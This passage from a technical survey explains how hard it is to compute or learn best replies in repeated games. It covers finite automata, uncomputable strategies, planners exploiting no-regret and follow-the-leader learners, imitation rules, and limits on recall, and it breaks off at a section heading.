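Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, had found the same pattern for games with many players whose machines are all known. Computing a best reply takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed but is difficult otherwise. If our 400 machines all play at once and each rewards the player separately, the player again needs one opening that passes every test. Similarly, Kalai and Stanford found that in typical equilibria of the kind they study, a player's strategy is no more complex than the product of its opponents' complexities.

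### A cap on the player's own machine

A single known machine is also hard to play against if the player has too few states to follow it. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails. The player needs three states to track this cycle and match every move. With two states, it can match at most two moves out of three, for example by always showing heads.

A player whose machine is limited in size must decide which of the opponent's states to treat alike, and the number of ways to do this grows exponentially with the size of the machines. Papadimitriou proved in *On players with a bounded number of states* (1992) that finding the best machine within a given size limit is NP-hard. Without the limit, the player could look for the best loop through the opponent's states.

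This result is a problem for theories in which players choose the best machine under a cap. A tighter cap makes a strategy easier to carry out, but it can make the best strategy harder to find. In some equilibria, it is easy to see that a strategy is a best reply. Tit-for-tat, for instance, is clearly a best reply to itself in a 100-round game if neither player has more than 99 states. But in general, we can't assume that a player with little computing power will find the best small machine, unless somebody with much more computing power designs it.

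### An opponent with a secret sequence

A player who doesn't know the opponent's machine has to learn about it by playing. Fortnow and Whang show how long this can take in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their opponent has n states and a secret sequence of n − 1 moves. It defects until the player makes exactly those moves in a row. It then cooperates for as long as the player defects, and starts over if the player cooperates.

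A player who knows the sequence can play it once and then defect forever, which averages 4. Anyone else gets at most 1 per round until they happen to play it. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences, and each round completes at most one new sequence, so whatever plan the player follows, some sequence won't come up in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. For a machine with 31 states, that is about a billion rounds. Gilboa and Samet's learning player also succeeds eventually, but it can't avoid this wait.

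Searching also lowers a player's payoff. A player who tries every sequence has to cooperate about half the time, and each cooperative move earns 0 instead of 1. The player therefore averages about 0.5 during the search, while the opponent averages 2.5. In a game of a million rounds, a player would do better to defect throughout than to search for a sequence of 30 moves.

### Why matching pennies is easier to learn

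Matching pennies leaves an opponent nothing to hide in this way, because no state of its machine is better than any other for a player who can predict the next move. Every lost round also tells the player that a prediction was wrong. Fortnow and Whang use these facts to build a player that wins every round from some point on, after a number of rounds polynomial in n:

1. The player repeats a fixed test sequence and notes the opponent's responses, which give a clue to the state that the opponent's machine has reached.
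2. For each pattern of responses, the player keeps a list of moves that have won from that point, and tries to add a move whenever the pattern comes up again.
3. If a move already on a list loses, two different states must have produced the same pattern. The player then lengthens the test sequence so that it separates those two states, and starts new lists.
4. Once a list has n² + 3n winning moves, the opponent's machine must be going round a loop. The player works out the loop and repeats the winning moves forever.

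There are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states to separate, so the third step can't happen more often than that. The player doesn't need to know n either. It can start by assuming that the opponent has two states and double the number whenever that turns out to be wrong.

In the worst case, these steps take roughly n⁹/8 rounds, or about 10¹⁷ for a machine with 100 states. That is far too many to play, but far fewer than the 6 × 10²⁹ rounds it could take to find a secret sequence of 99 moves.

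Makarov proved that a fixed machine needs about 2ⁿ states to beat every n-state opponent. This does not rule out a learning player that can do so, because the player is a program that can store data, and a few thousand bits of storage give it more states than the machines that beat every 1,000-state opponent.

### Machines that use chance

If a machine can toss coins during play, secret sequences work in matching pennies too. The machine can show heads or tails at random until the player completes the sequence, and then always show heads. Freund and colleagues note that learning to play well against such machines can again take exponentially many rounds.

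They also prove that this difficulty disappears if every state is easy to reach, meaning that a player who moves at random has a better than even chance of visiting all the states within a polynomial number of rounds. A program can then learn to play any game almost optimally in polynomial time, even though the opponent's actions are random. The program estimates how each state's coin is weighted, builds an approximate copy of the machine, and computes the best loop for the copy.

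The program can do this because the player's own moves still determine the opponent's next state. If chance also affects the next state, even a player that knows the opponent's whole design generally can't tell which state the opponent is in. The player has to assign a probability to each state and revise these probabilities after every round. Freund and colleagues show that even approximating the best expected payoff to within order 1/√n is then PSPACE-complete when the number of rounds is polynomial in n. It is therefore as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. These problems include everything in NP, such as satisfiability, and probably much harder ones.

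A best reply may not exist. Fortnow and Whang describe a small machine with random transitions that plays matching pennies. An opponent who shows tails for k rounds and heads forever after has an expected payoff of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Showing tails for one more round always raises this payoff, but an opponent who shows tails forever gets −1. This hardly matters in practice, since an opponent who switches to heads after ten rounds is within 0.001 of the unreachable limit of 1.

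### Programs with no computable best reply

A Turing machine can always find a best reply to a finite machine, but not to every computer program. Vicki Knoblauch showed this in 1994 with a strategy for the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that a program can play and that has a best reply, though no program can play that reply. Nachbar and Zame proved the same for a large class of games with discounting.

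Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, use an opponent that asks an endless series of questions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we could number all computer programs and treat the player's moves in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as answers about programs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each question is what the program does when it runs with its own number as input. Cooperating means "it stops with output 0" and defecting means "it stops with some other output". If the program never stops, either answer is acceptable.

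In all other rounds, both players are supposed to cooperate. Each round, the opponent runs the numbered programs for a few more steps. It defects forever if it finds that an earlier answer was wrong or if the player defects outside the quiz.

The opponent's strategy is computable because each round requires only a limited number of steps. There is also a best reply, which is to answer every question correctly and cooperate in between. This reply earns an average of 3, since the quiz rounds become too rare to affect the long-run average.

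No program can answer every question correctly. Suppose one did. We could then write a second program that takes a number, computes the first program's answer about that number, and outputs 1 if the answer was "output 0" and 0 if it was "some other output". The second program always stops, and it has a number of its own. If we run it on that number, its output contradicts the first program's answer, so the answer was wrong. Every program therefore makes a mistake sooner or later, and the opponent eventually discovers it. From then on, the program gets at most 1 per round.

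Dargaj and Simonsen also worked out which games allow such opponents. If the player has at least two actions, a game allows them exactly when the opponent's action can change the most that the player can earn in a round. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, but matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors don't, because the most the player can earn is 1 whatever the opponent does. In those two games, a player who knows the opponent's program can run it to find the next move and then play the winning action.

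Fortnow and Whang rely on the same distinction when they separate games that a player can learn quickly from games that may take exponentially long:

| Opponent | Matching pennies | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Known machine with n states | a computer finds a best reply in polynomial time | a computer finds a best reply in polynomial time |
| Unknown machine with n states | the player can learn to win in a polynomial number of rounds | the player may need 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds |
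| Program with polynomial running time | one program eventually wins every round against any such opponent | some opponents have a best reply, but no program comes close to it |

The program in the last row for matching pennies starts by playing as if the opponent were running the first program on a list of all polynomial-time programs. After each loss, it moves to the next program on the list. It reaches the right one after a finite number of losses, though this may take an extremely long time.

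The opponent in the quiz need not be acting against its own interest. Dargaj and Simonsen show that a program with no computable best reply can be part of an equilibrium whenever some equilibrium gives the player more than the opponent can limit the player to with a fixed action. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, but Deadlock, a game in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, does not. Deadlock has strategies with no computable best reply, but none of them is part of an equilibrium.

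### How far a program falls short

The quiz depends on the game never ending. By round 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹, the opponent has asked only 1,000 questions. Some program contains a list of the 1,000 correct answers, though possibly nobody knows which program does. With discounting, the rounds after some point count for almost nothing, so a finite list of moves can always come as close as we like to the best possible payoff. Nachbar and Zame's result therefore rules out a perfect reply by a program but not a nearly perfect one.

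In games scored by long-run average payoff, programs can fall much further short. Fortnow and Whang constructed an opponent for the Prisoner's Dilemma that runs in polynomial time and holds every program to an average of at most 2.5, although the best reply averages 4. The opponent divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, it tests whether the player is running a particular program by checking what that program would have done in one earlier round. If that matches the player's actual move, the opponent defects for the whole phase.

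A player running the suspected program fails this test repeatedly. Each time, the punishment lasts about as long as the whole game before it. Even if the player got 4 in every earlier round, getting 1 throughout the punishment lowers its average to (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Fortnow and Whang count the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, so earning more between punishments doesn't help. The best reply avoids punishment by making the move the suspected program would not have made, but no single program can do this for every program on the list, including itself.

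### Opponents with limited time or memory

*Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) studies programs in games of finite length, where a best reply is only a list of moves, and shows that this list can be very hard to find. The opponent can run a single program that checks all 400 tests, instead of drawing one of our 400 machines at random. The program defects during the opening, then cooperates for the rest of the game only if the player has passed every test.

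Deciding whether any reply can earn a given total against an opponent with polynomial running time is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a correct list of moves is quick to check. If the opponent can solve NP problems in a single step, finding a best reply to it belongs to a class of still harder problems, and the same happens at each higher level of computing power. Some learning rules can also be hard to reply to.

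Finding a best reply to an opponent with limited memory is PSPACE-complete. Chen, Tang and Wang also prove, under a standard conjecture about computing with limited memory, that some strategies have no best reply that fits into a fixed multiple of the space the strategies themselves take up.

This is consistent with the rule that a best reply needs no more states than the opponent's machine, because Chen, Tang and Wang count the length of the program as well as the memory it uses. An opponent with N bits of memory has up to 2ᴺ states, and N bits are enough to keep track of which one it is in. But the player's instructions for what to do in each of those states may be very long, even if the opponent's program is short.

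Limits on computing can also create new equilibria in endless games. Suppose the opponent lets the player choose in the first round between taking turns defecting, which gives each an average payoff of 2, and answering a series of difficult questions. As long as the answers are right, both cooperate and average 3, but after one mistake, the opponent defects forever. A player who lacks the computing time to answer chooses to take turns, and neither side can then gain by changing its strategy. With more computing time, the player would choose the questions, so taking turns would no longer be an equilibrium.

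### How much protection this gives a weaker player

A weaker player may be safe if a stronger one can't work out how to exploit it. In matching pennies, where the weaker player most needs this protection, a complicated machine doesn't provide it for long, because the stronger player only has to predict the next move and can learn to do so in polynomially many rounds. Moves that look random protect a program better. Freund and colleagues note that even small circuits can use the recent history to compute moves that no efficient learner can predict.

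In the Prisoner's Dilemma, good replies can be much harder to find than to play, but this difficulty often hurts the weaker player too. Suppose a secret sequence of moves leads to mutual cooperation. The player who set it gets 3 per round against an opponent who knows the sequence, but only 1 against one who has given up looking for it and always defects. Similarly, Gilboa and Samet's three-state machine averages 3.5 only because its opponent finds the best reply.

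The hardness results also describe the worst case. They rule out a method that quickly finds a good reply to every opponent, but not one that does so for most of the opponents a player will meet. Software now solves many satisfiability problems with thousands of unknowns, so a player who wants to use such a problem to keep opponents from finding a good reply has to choose a hard one.

Even when the best reply is too hard to compute, a good one may be easy to find. In the example with 400 possible machines, a player who tosses a coin for each opening move has a 7/8 chance of passing any one test, because each test offers three alternatives and the player fails only by missing all three. The player's expected payoff is 7/8 × 4 + 1/8 × 1, or about 3.6 per round, compared with at most 4 for the best opening. Against the program that checks all 400 tests together, the same player would almost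 certainly fail and get 1. The weaker player's protection therefore depends less on how hard the best reply is to compute than on how much the opponent loses by using a reply that is easier to find.

An opponent that needs an enormous machine can also be easy to play well against. Freund and colleagues give examples in a game they call contract, in which the player gets 1 if both sides sign and nothing otherwise. One opponent signs only if the player has recently made a sacrifice, meaning that the player refused to sign when the opponent was willing. If the opponent looks for a sacrifice either two or three rounds earlier, the player can alternate between refusing and signing. The opponent then signs every time, and the player gets an average of 0.5 per round, the most it can get.

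In general, the opponent may look for sacrifices in any subset of the last ℓ rounds. Representing this opponent as a finite machine may require exponentially many states. But a simple program can get at least half the best possible payoff after at most about ℓ³ rounds of preparation, or 125,000 rounds for ℓ = 50.

Another opponent signs only while the share of rounds in which both have signed is below a secret threshold. No finite machine can track this share exactly. The player can still find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range where it might lie, and makes at most about 40 wrong predictions in a million rounds.

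A player can look for such patterns without much risk. Powers and Shoham designed a learning program that comes close to a best reply against a class of opponents with bounded memory, while guaranteeing a minimum payoff against everyone else.

Players may also reach stable play just by replying well to what they have learned about each other. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies players who infer a strategy that fits the opponent's moves and choose a reply to it. If each player initially gives the opponent's true strategy some probability, and some further conditions hold, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Simulations of five games with a small language model agreed with the theory.

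This guarantee covers only the course that play takes, so the players never have to work out what would have happened if they had played differently. If a player mistakes a secret-sequence machine for one that always defects, and so always defects too, their play looks exactly like an equilibrium, even though entering the right sequence would have unlocked a payoff of 4 per round.

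## Planning against an opponent that runs a learning algorithm

Programs that bid in auctions or set prices often learn in a simpler way than the players in the last section, who try to identify the opponent's machine. These programs keep a score for each of their own actions and favour the actions that have done best so far. A planner is an opponent who knows such a learner's rule and chooses a whole sequence of actions to profit from it.

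The planner knows the learner's rule, which is short, so it has no secret sequence to search for. But each of the planner's actions changes the learner's scores, which affect everything the learner does later. The planner may have to give up payoffs now for larger ones thousands of rounds later.

### How the learners choose

Suppose the game lasts T rounds. An action's score is the total payoff it would have earned so far against the planner's actual moves. Three definitions cover most of the research:

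- Follow-the-leader plays the action with the highest score and breaks ties in a fixed order.
- Multiplicative weights picks action i with probability exp(ηhᵢ) / (exp(ηh₁) + … + exp(ηhₘ)), where hᵢ is the score of action i, m is the number of actions and η is the step size. With η = 0.01, an action that is 100 points ahead of another is 2.7 times as likely, and one that is 1,000 points ahead is about 22,000 times as likely.
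- A mean-based learner is any learner that plays an action with probability at most γ once its score is more than γT behind another's, where γ tends to 0 as the game gets longer. With T = 10,000 and γ = 0.05, an action that trails by more than 500 points gets a probability of at most 5%.

Follow-the-leader is mean-based, and so is multiplicative weights unless its step size is extremely small.

A learner's regret is the total payoff that the best single action in hindsight would have earned, minus the total payoff that the learner earned. A learner is called no-regret if its regret per round tends to 0 as the game gets longer, so that its average payoff ends up no worse than that action's. Multiplicative weights is no-regret if η shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/√T, but follow-the-leader is not no-regret.

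### A two-move pattern that beats follow-the-leader

In matching pennies, let the planner be the player who wins when the coins differ, and call the two sides a and b. A learner using follow-the-leader starts with a, so the planner shows b and wins. The learner would have done better with b, so it switches to b, and the planner wins again by showing a. Each side would now have won the learner one round, and the learner goes back to a. The planner wins every round by alternating b and a.

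This works only if the planner knows how the learner breaks ties. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, remove the recurring ties by adding a third action for the learner, c, which pays the planner 0 and the learner a tiny amount δ:

| | Learner plays a | Learner plays b | Learner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays a | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, δ |
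| Planner plays b | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, δ |

The planner's payoff comes first in each cell. If the planner alternates b and a, the game starts like this:

| Round | Scores of a, b and c | Learner | Planner | Planner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | a | b | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, δ | b | a | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2δ | c | b | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3δ | b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 4δ | c | b | 0 |

From then on, the planner wins every other round and averages about 1/2. If it instead announced a fixed mixed action and the learner replied optimally, it could get at most 0, which is its commitment payoff. The learner would play c against an even mix and would match whichever side a mix clearly favoured. Ahmadi and colleagues call the amount by which the best sequence of actions beats commitment the "deception bonus". In this game, the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

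The planner's pattern needs a machine with only two states, while the learner needs more and more states to keep track of its scores as the game goes on. The extra states don't protect the learner, because the planner knows the learner's rule and the learner, unlike a player with a random cycle, never randomises.

Multiplicative weights does randomise, which protects it much better. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) calculates what a planner earns by alternating against it in ordinary matching pennies. In every other round, the scores are level, the learner picks each side with equal probability and the planner gets 0 on average. In the rounds between, the learner leans slightly towards one side and the planner gets tanh η on average, which is close to η when η is small. With η = 0.01, the planner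 gains about 50 points in 10,000 rounds, and by the paper's bounds no other plan can earn noticeably more. Since η shrinks as the game gets longer, the planner's average gain per round tends to 0.

The same holds for any no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. Some single action, played throughout against the planner's moves, would have earned the learner at least the value of the game, so a no-regret learner must earn nearly that much.

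### A no-regret learner that loses anyway

In games that are not zero-sum, a learner can have almost no regret and still let the planner earn far more than the commitment payoff. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give an example with three actions for the learner. With one small payoff set at 0.01, it looks like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
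| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner, whose payoff again comes first, wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner announces that it will play Bottom with probability above one half, the learner plays Middle and the planner gets −2. If the probability is one half or less, the planner can't average more than 0, whichever column the learner picks. The commitment payoff is therefore 0.

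Now suppose that the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the planner plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. Against follow-the-leader, this has the following effect:

1. For 500 rounds, the learner plays Left and the planner gets 0. The scores of Left, Middle and Right are then 5, −500 and 0.
2. When the planner switches to Bottom, Left loses a point per round. The learner stays with Left for six more rounds.
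3. For the last 494 rounds, the learner plays Right and the planner gets 2 each time. Middle gains a point per round but catches up only when the game is over.

The planner earns 988 points, almost 1 per round. Deng and colleagues prove that this plan works against every mean-based learner if the small payoff shrinks slowly enough as the game gets longer.

The learner ends up with −1 point. Playing either Middle or Right in every round would have earned 0, so its regret is only 1 point. But the planner played Bottom in each of the last 494 rounds, when Middle would have earned the learner 1 point per round. The learner avoided Middle because of losses from an earlier phase of the game.

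### Learners that hold the planner to the commitment payoff

This learner would have gained 494 points by playing Middle whenever it played Right. A learner has no swap regret if no set of replacements like this one would have gained it more than a negligible amount per round.

Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a planner can't average more than the commitment payoff against a learner with no swap regret. For each action b that the learner plays, the frequencies of the planner's moves in those rounds form a mixed action. If b were clearly not a best reply to this mixed action, the learner would have swap regret. So b is nearly a best reply, and the planner has earned about what it would have got in those rounds by announcing the mixed action in advance, which is at most the commitment payoff.

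*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for every learner with substantial swap regret, there is a game in which a planner beats the commitment payoff by a fixed amount per round. A standard method turns any no-regret learner into one with no swap regret, so a programmer who knows about this weakness can guard against it. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the planner's payoff may still approach the commitment payoff very slowly. In games with private information or several moves per round, learners need stronger conditions than no swap regret.

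The planner can get close to the commitment payoff against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is redundant. It plays a mixed action close to the one it would have announced, adjusted so that the reply it wants is strictly best for the learner. Every other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one only rarely.

To plan against a learner, the planner has to know the learner's payoffs or discover them during play. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed to discover the right mixed action is exponential in the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomial against any learner with no swap regret. The planner can't exploit a learner with no swap regret, but it does benefit from this faster discovery.

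When the learner has only two actions, having no regret is the same as having no swap regret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner therefore gets no more than the commitment payoff of 1 per round in the long run. Whatever the planner does, defecting scores one point more per round than cooperating, so follow-the-leader defects in every round after the first and can't keep up mutual cooperation. Gilboa and Samet's three-state machine would earn nothing extra from such a learner. Its blackmail works on opponents who see that cooperating now brings cooperation later, but this learner scores its actions as if they had no effect on the planner's moves.

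### A plan as hard to find as a round trip

The planner's trick in the three-action game needs only one switch, but in larger games the planner has to manage many scores at once. Deng and colleagues describe this as steering a point through a space with one dimension for each of the learner's actions. The scores are the point's coordinates, the planner's moves shift the point, and the learner's reply depends on which region the point is in. Deng and colleagues didn't know how to compute the best path.

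Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis showed in 2024 that no fast method exists against follow-the-leader unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a fast method. They translate the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, using one-way roads, into a game. This problem is NP-hard. The planner's actions are the roads. The learner has one action for each town and an "alarm" for each town. The planner earns 1 if its road leaves the town that the learner has picked, and 0 otherwise. When the planner plays the road from town v to town w, the learner's scores change as follows:

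| Learner's action | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Town w | +1 |
| Town v | −4, or −0.1 if v is the starting town |
| Alarm for town v | +0.85 |
| All others | 0 |

The learner's tie-breaking rule makes it begin at the starting town. After each move, the town where the road ends has the highest score, so the learner follows the planner along its route. If the planner returns to any town other than the starting one, that town's score is −2, so the learner picks an alarm instead. The planner can return to the starting town once, because that town's score is then 0.9, just above the score of a single alarm. But if the planner leaves the starting town a second time, that town's alarm rises to 1.7, and the planner earns nothing in the next round.

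With n towns, the game lasts n + 1 rounds, so the planner can earn 1 in every round only by visiting all n towns and returning to the start in the last round.

Assos and colleagues illustrate this with five towns and seven roads: 1→5, 1→2, 5→2, 2→4, 4→1, 4→3 and 3→1. The round trip 1→5→2→4→3→1 earns 6 points in six rounds. A planner who takes the road from 4 straight back to 1 misses town 3 and earns only 5. Both roads out of town 4 earn 1 point immediately, and a planner who takes the wrong one doesn't lose a point until two rounds later. The planner can try every route through five towns, but a thousand towns have far too many routes to try, and no known fast method always finds a round trip.

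### From one lost point to a loss in every round

The 2024 result rules out a fast method that always finds the best plan, but missing the best plan by a single point may not matter in a long game. The result also concerns follow-the-leader, which isn't a no-regret learner and may be a special case because it can jump to a new action in any round.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both weaknesses. They proved that unless P = NP, every fast planner falls short of the best plan against multiplicative weights by at least cT points in some games, for some constant c above 0. They start from a travelling-salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2, where even finding a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest is NP-hard. In the game, the planner plays each road many times in a row, so that even a slow learner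 has time to follow, and shorter roads are worth twice as many points as longer ones. The planner again loses points to alarms if it uses a town too often. The number of actions can grow much more slowly than the number of rounds.

Both proofs restrict the planner to fixed actions, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that allowing mixed actions doesn't make its task easier. Mixed actions do make commitment easier, because a linear program finds the best one quickly. The paper's result also covers every deterministic mean-based rule, as long as γ shrinks fast enough.

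They use the independent-set problem, in which one has to choose as many points of a network as possible without choosing two that share a link. The game gives the planner three kinds of action:

1. Setup lowers the scores of all the learner's actions that could pay the planner. After a long setup phase, each of these scores is −k, for some large k.
2. Activating a point for 3k/2 rounds raises the score of that point's paying action to k/2.
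3. Harvesting the point pays the planner nearly 1 per round and lowers the score by 1 each time, so it works for about k/2 rounds.

The learner also has an alarm action for each link, whose score rises as the planner activates the points at either end. If the planner has activated both, the alarm's score is 3k/2, above the k/2 of a paying action, so the learner plays the alarm. Harvesting doesn't lower the alarm's score. The planner can therefore earn a lot only by choosing many points with no links between them. A planner who mixes actions could spread its effort over many points at once, and the hardest part of the proof is showing that an unlinked set of points can still be recovered from the planner's total use of each action.

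| Result | Learner | What no fast planner can guarantee, unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Assos and colleagues, 2024 | follow-the-leader | coming within less than one point of the best plan |
| Assos and colleagues, 2025 | multiplicative weights | losing less than cT points |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026 | follow-the-leader, even in zero-sum games | any fixed share of the best total |
| Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026 | mean-based learners in general | losing less than cT points, even with mixed actions |

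Follow-the-leader can have large regret, so the planner's best total need not be close to the value of the game. This helps explain the result of Ahmadi and colleagues, which may seem surprising because zero-sum games are usually the easy case. It is an open question whether their result still holds if all payoffs are whole numbers that are small compared with T.

### Where the planner's task is easy

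Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a planner facing a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game needs only to play a best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round, without looking ahead. This earns at least the value of the game in every round, and the learner's regret limits how much more any plan could earn in total. The planner's average shortfall per round, compared with the best plan, therefore tends to 0.

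The planner can also compute its best plan if it has few actions. The learner's scores depend only on how often the planner has used each action, not on the order. Ahmadi and colleagues use dynamic programming to find the best way to reach each combination of counts from the results for one round fewer. Over 1,000 rounds, there are about half a million combinations with two actions, which a computer can handle easily, but more than 10²³ with ten actions.

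For any fixed game, this calculation takes polynomial time in the number of rounds, T. The hardness results don't contradict this, because they concern games that get larger as T grows.

If the learner considers only the last m rounds, the planner can look for the best loop, just as it would against any opponent with limited recall. Following this loop loses a fixed number of points at the beginning and end of the game. With k actions, there are kᵐ states to search, so this is practical only when m is small.

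For longer memories, Ahmadi and colleagues showed how to get at least half the best total when the planner's payoffs are never negative. They divide the game into blocks of m rounds. Under the best plan, the planner earns at least half of the total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks. The planner can therefore aim for payoff in that set of blocks and use the others only to prepare the learner's memory for the next block. For a fixed number of actions, the time to compute this plan grows polynomially with m.

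Some larger games also have enough structure to allow fast methods. Braverman and co-authors showed in 2018 that a seller who repeatedly auctions an item to a mean-based buyer can take almost the entire gain from trade, which is more than the seller could get from a buyer who reasons strategically. Researchers have since found efficient plans for some kinds of contracts and for advisers who choose what information to reveal.

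### Profiting without the best plan

As with finite machines, a planner who can't find the best plan can still do well with a worse one. A planner who knows the learner's rule can simulate any plan in advance, and gains from any plan that earns more than the commitment payoff. In the game based on the travelling-salesman problem, a road connects every pair of towns, so it is easy to find a tour. Every road pays one or two units, so any tour should earn at least about half as much as the best one.

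A fast planner can guarantee less in the games based on independent sets. The bounds in the proof imply that, unless P = NP, no fast planner can be sure of even 30% of the best total in all such games. But Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stress that these are worst cases, with payoffs designed to make planning hard. They don't know whether planning would still be hard after small random changes to the payoffs.

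Some small games require a very long plan. Ahmadi and colleagues describe one in which the planner can win a prize only when six of the learner's scores are at 0 and a seventh is slightly above 0. The planner has five actions, and all payoffs except the prize are whole numbers of at most 19. Reaching that point takes 12,900 rounds, and no short repeating pattern reaches it.

Random games give a rough idea of how much planning is worth in more typical cases. Ahmadi and colleagues drew all payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and computed the deception bonus against follow-the-leader, using 500 games for each setting. The average bonus was large in zero-sum games and increased with the number of actions. It was consistently low in games without the zero-sum restriction. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that such games often contain outcomes that suit both players, which leaves less to gain from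 deception. These results provide little evidence about no-regret learners, which keep the planner's average payoff close to the value of the game in zero-sum games.

### Imitating the more successful player

A learner can also avoid exploitation with a much simpler rule. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) study a player who copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. The game must be symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and payoff function. Matching pennies is not symmetric, because one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

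Duersch and colleagues test the imitator against a worst-case opponent, who knows the imitator's rule and first action, has unlimited foresight and cares only about outscoring the imitator. In rock-paper-scissors, this opponent wins every round by playing whatever beats its own last action, which the imitator is about to copy. The researchers prove that in games with finitely many actions, an opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the game contains a set of actions like rock, paper and scissors, where each action is outscored by another in the set.

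The imitator changes its action only after losing a round, and then copies the winning action. To win again, the opponent needs an action that beats the copied one, and the same is true after each later win. If this chain of winning actions never returns to an earlier action, it must end. In a symmetric game with two actions, it ends after one step, so the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest payoff difference in a single round.

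In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an imitator who starts by cooperating follows the grim strategy, because once it defects it never earns less than its opponent and so never switches back. The opponent can outscore the imitator by 4 points once, but then both get 1 in every later round. An opponent who cares about its own average does better to cooperate forever, which gives both players 3 per round.

The theorem also covers many economic models, including price competition and contributions to a public good. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) extends it to symmetric games with many players. Duersch and colleagues began with an experiment in which people easily beat every learning program except the imitator. The theorem only limits how far the imitator can fall behind its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an imitator that starts by defecting never falls behind, but it also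 never averages a payoff above 1 against an opponent that protects itself.

### Regret that counts the opponent's responses

Ordinary regret compares a player's payoff with what another action would have earned if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. This comparison makes sense only if the opponent doesn't react to the player's actions. Two tit-for-tat players get 300 points each in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Constant defection would have earned 400 against the same moves, so each has a regret of 100. But a player who always defected would actually have got only 4 + 99 = 103 points, because the opponent would have retaliated from the second round on.

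*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of regret that compares a player's total with what another strategy would have earned if the opponent had responded to it. The best reply to tit-for-tat earns 301 points, so a tit-for-tat player's regret falls from 100 points to 1.

A learner can't always keep this kind of regret low. If the opponent punishes one early move forever, the learner may make that move before it can know the consequences. Liu and colleagues therefore require players to behave similarly after similar recent histories, so that the effects of old moves fade. They also limit how much the comparison strategy may vary over time.

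They give three learning methods for these conditions, each with a limitation. One assumes access to a solver for a difficult optimisation problem, one uses a simplified version of the regret, and one needs opponents who change their strategies slowly. In their experiments, learners who minimised the new measures reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs in games such as the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each is safer acting alone.

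## Whether the limit falls on memory, randomness or running time

Most of the results so far concern players with a limited number of states. But a player might remember only the last few rounds, have only a few random bits, or have too little time for long calculations. A strategy can be easy under one of these limits and impossible under another, so we need to check which conclusions still hold when the limit changes.

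### Recall compared with states

Neyman notes that a machine with one state for each possible record of the last m rounds can carry out any strategy with recall m. With two actions per player, this machine has 4ᵐ states.

The reverse doesn't hold, because even a three-state machine can play a strategy that needs unlimited recall. One example is the strategy that overlooks one defection and punishes the second forever.

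How much recall grim needs depends on which of two definitions of recall theorists use. If players recall only their opponent's moves, grim needs unlimited recall even though it has only two states, because the defection it is punishing may have happened any number of rounds ago. If players also recall their own moves, one round is enough, because grim defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. The results below use this second definition.

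The conclusions about the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly still hold when the limit is on recall. In the 100-round game, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself if both players recall between 1 and 98 rounds. To defect only in round 100, a player must tell it apart from round 99, but a player who recalls 98 rounds remembers the same 98 outcomes of mutual cooperation in both.

Gilboa and Samet's three-state machine has no finite recall, because during a long run of mutual defection it must remember whether the opponent betrayed it before the run began. But a player can instead use a version with recall 4, which forgets a betrayal after three rounds of mutual defection. An opponent who betrays this version and waits for it to forget gets 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 1.4 per round. This is less than the 1.5 from always cooperating, so the blackmail still works.

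### How long recall protects a player

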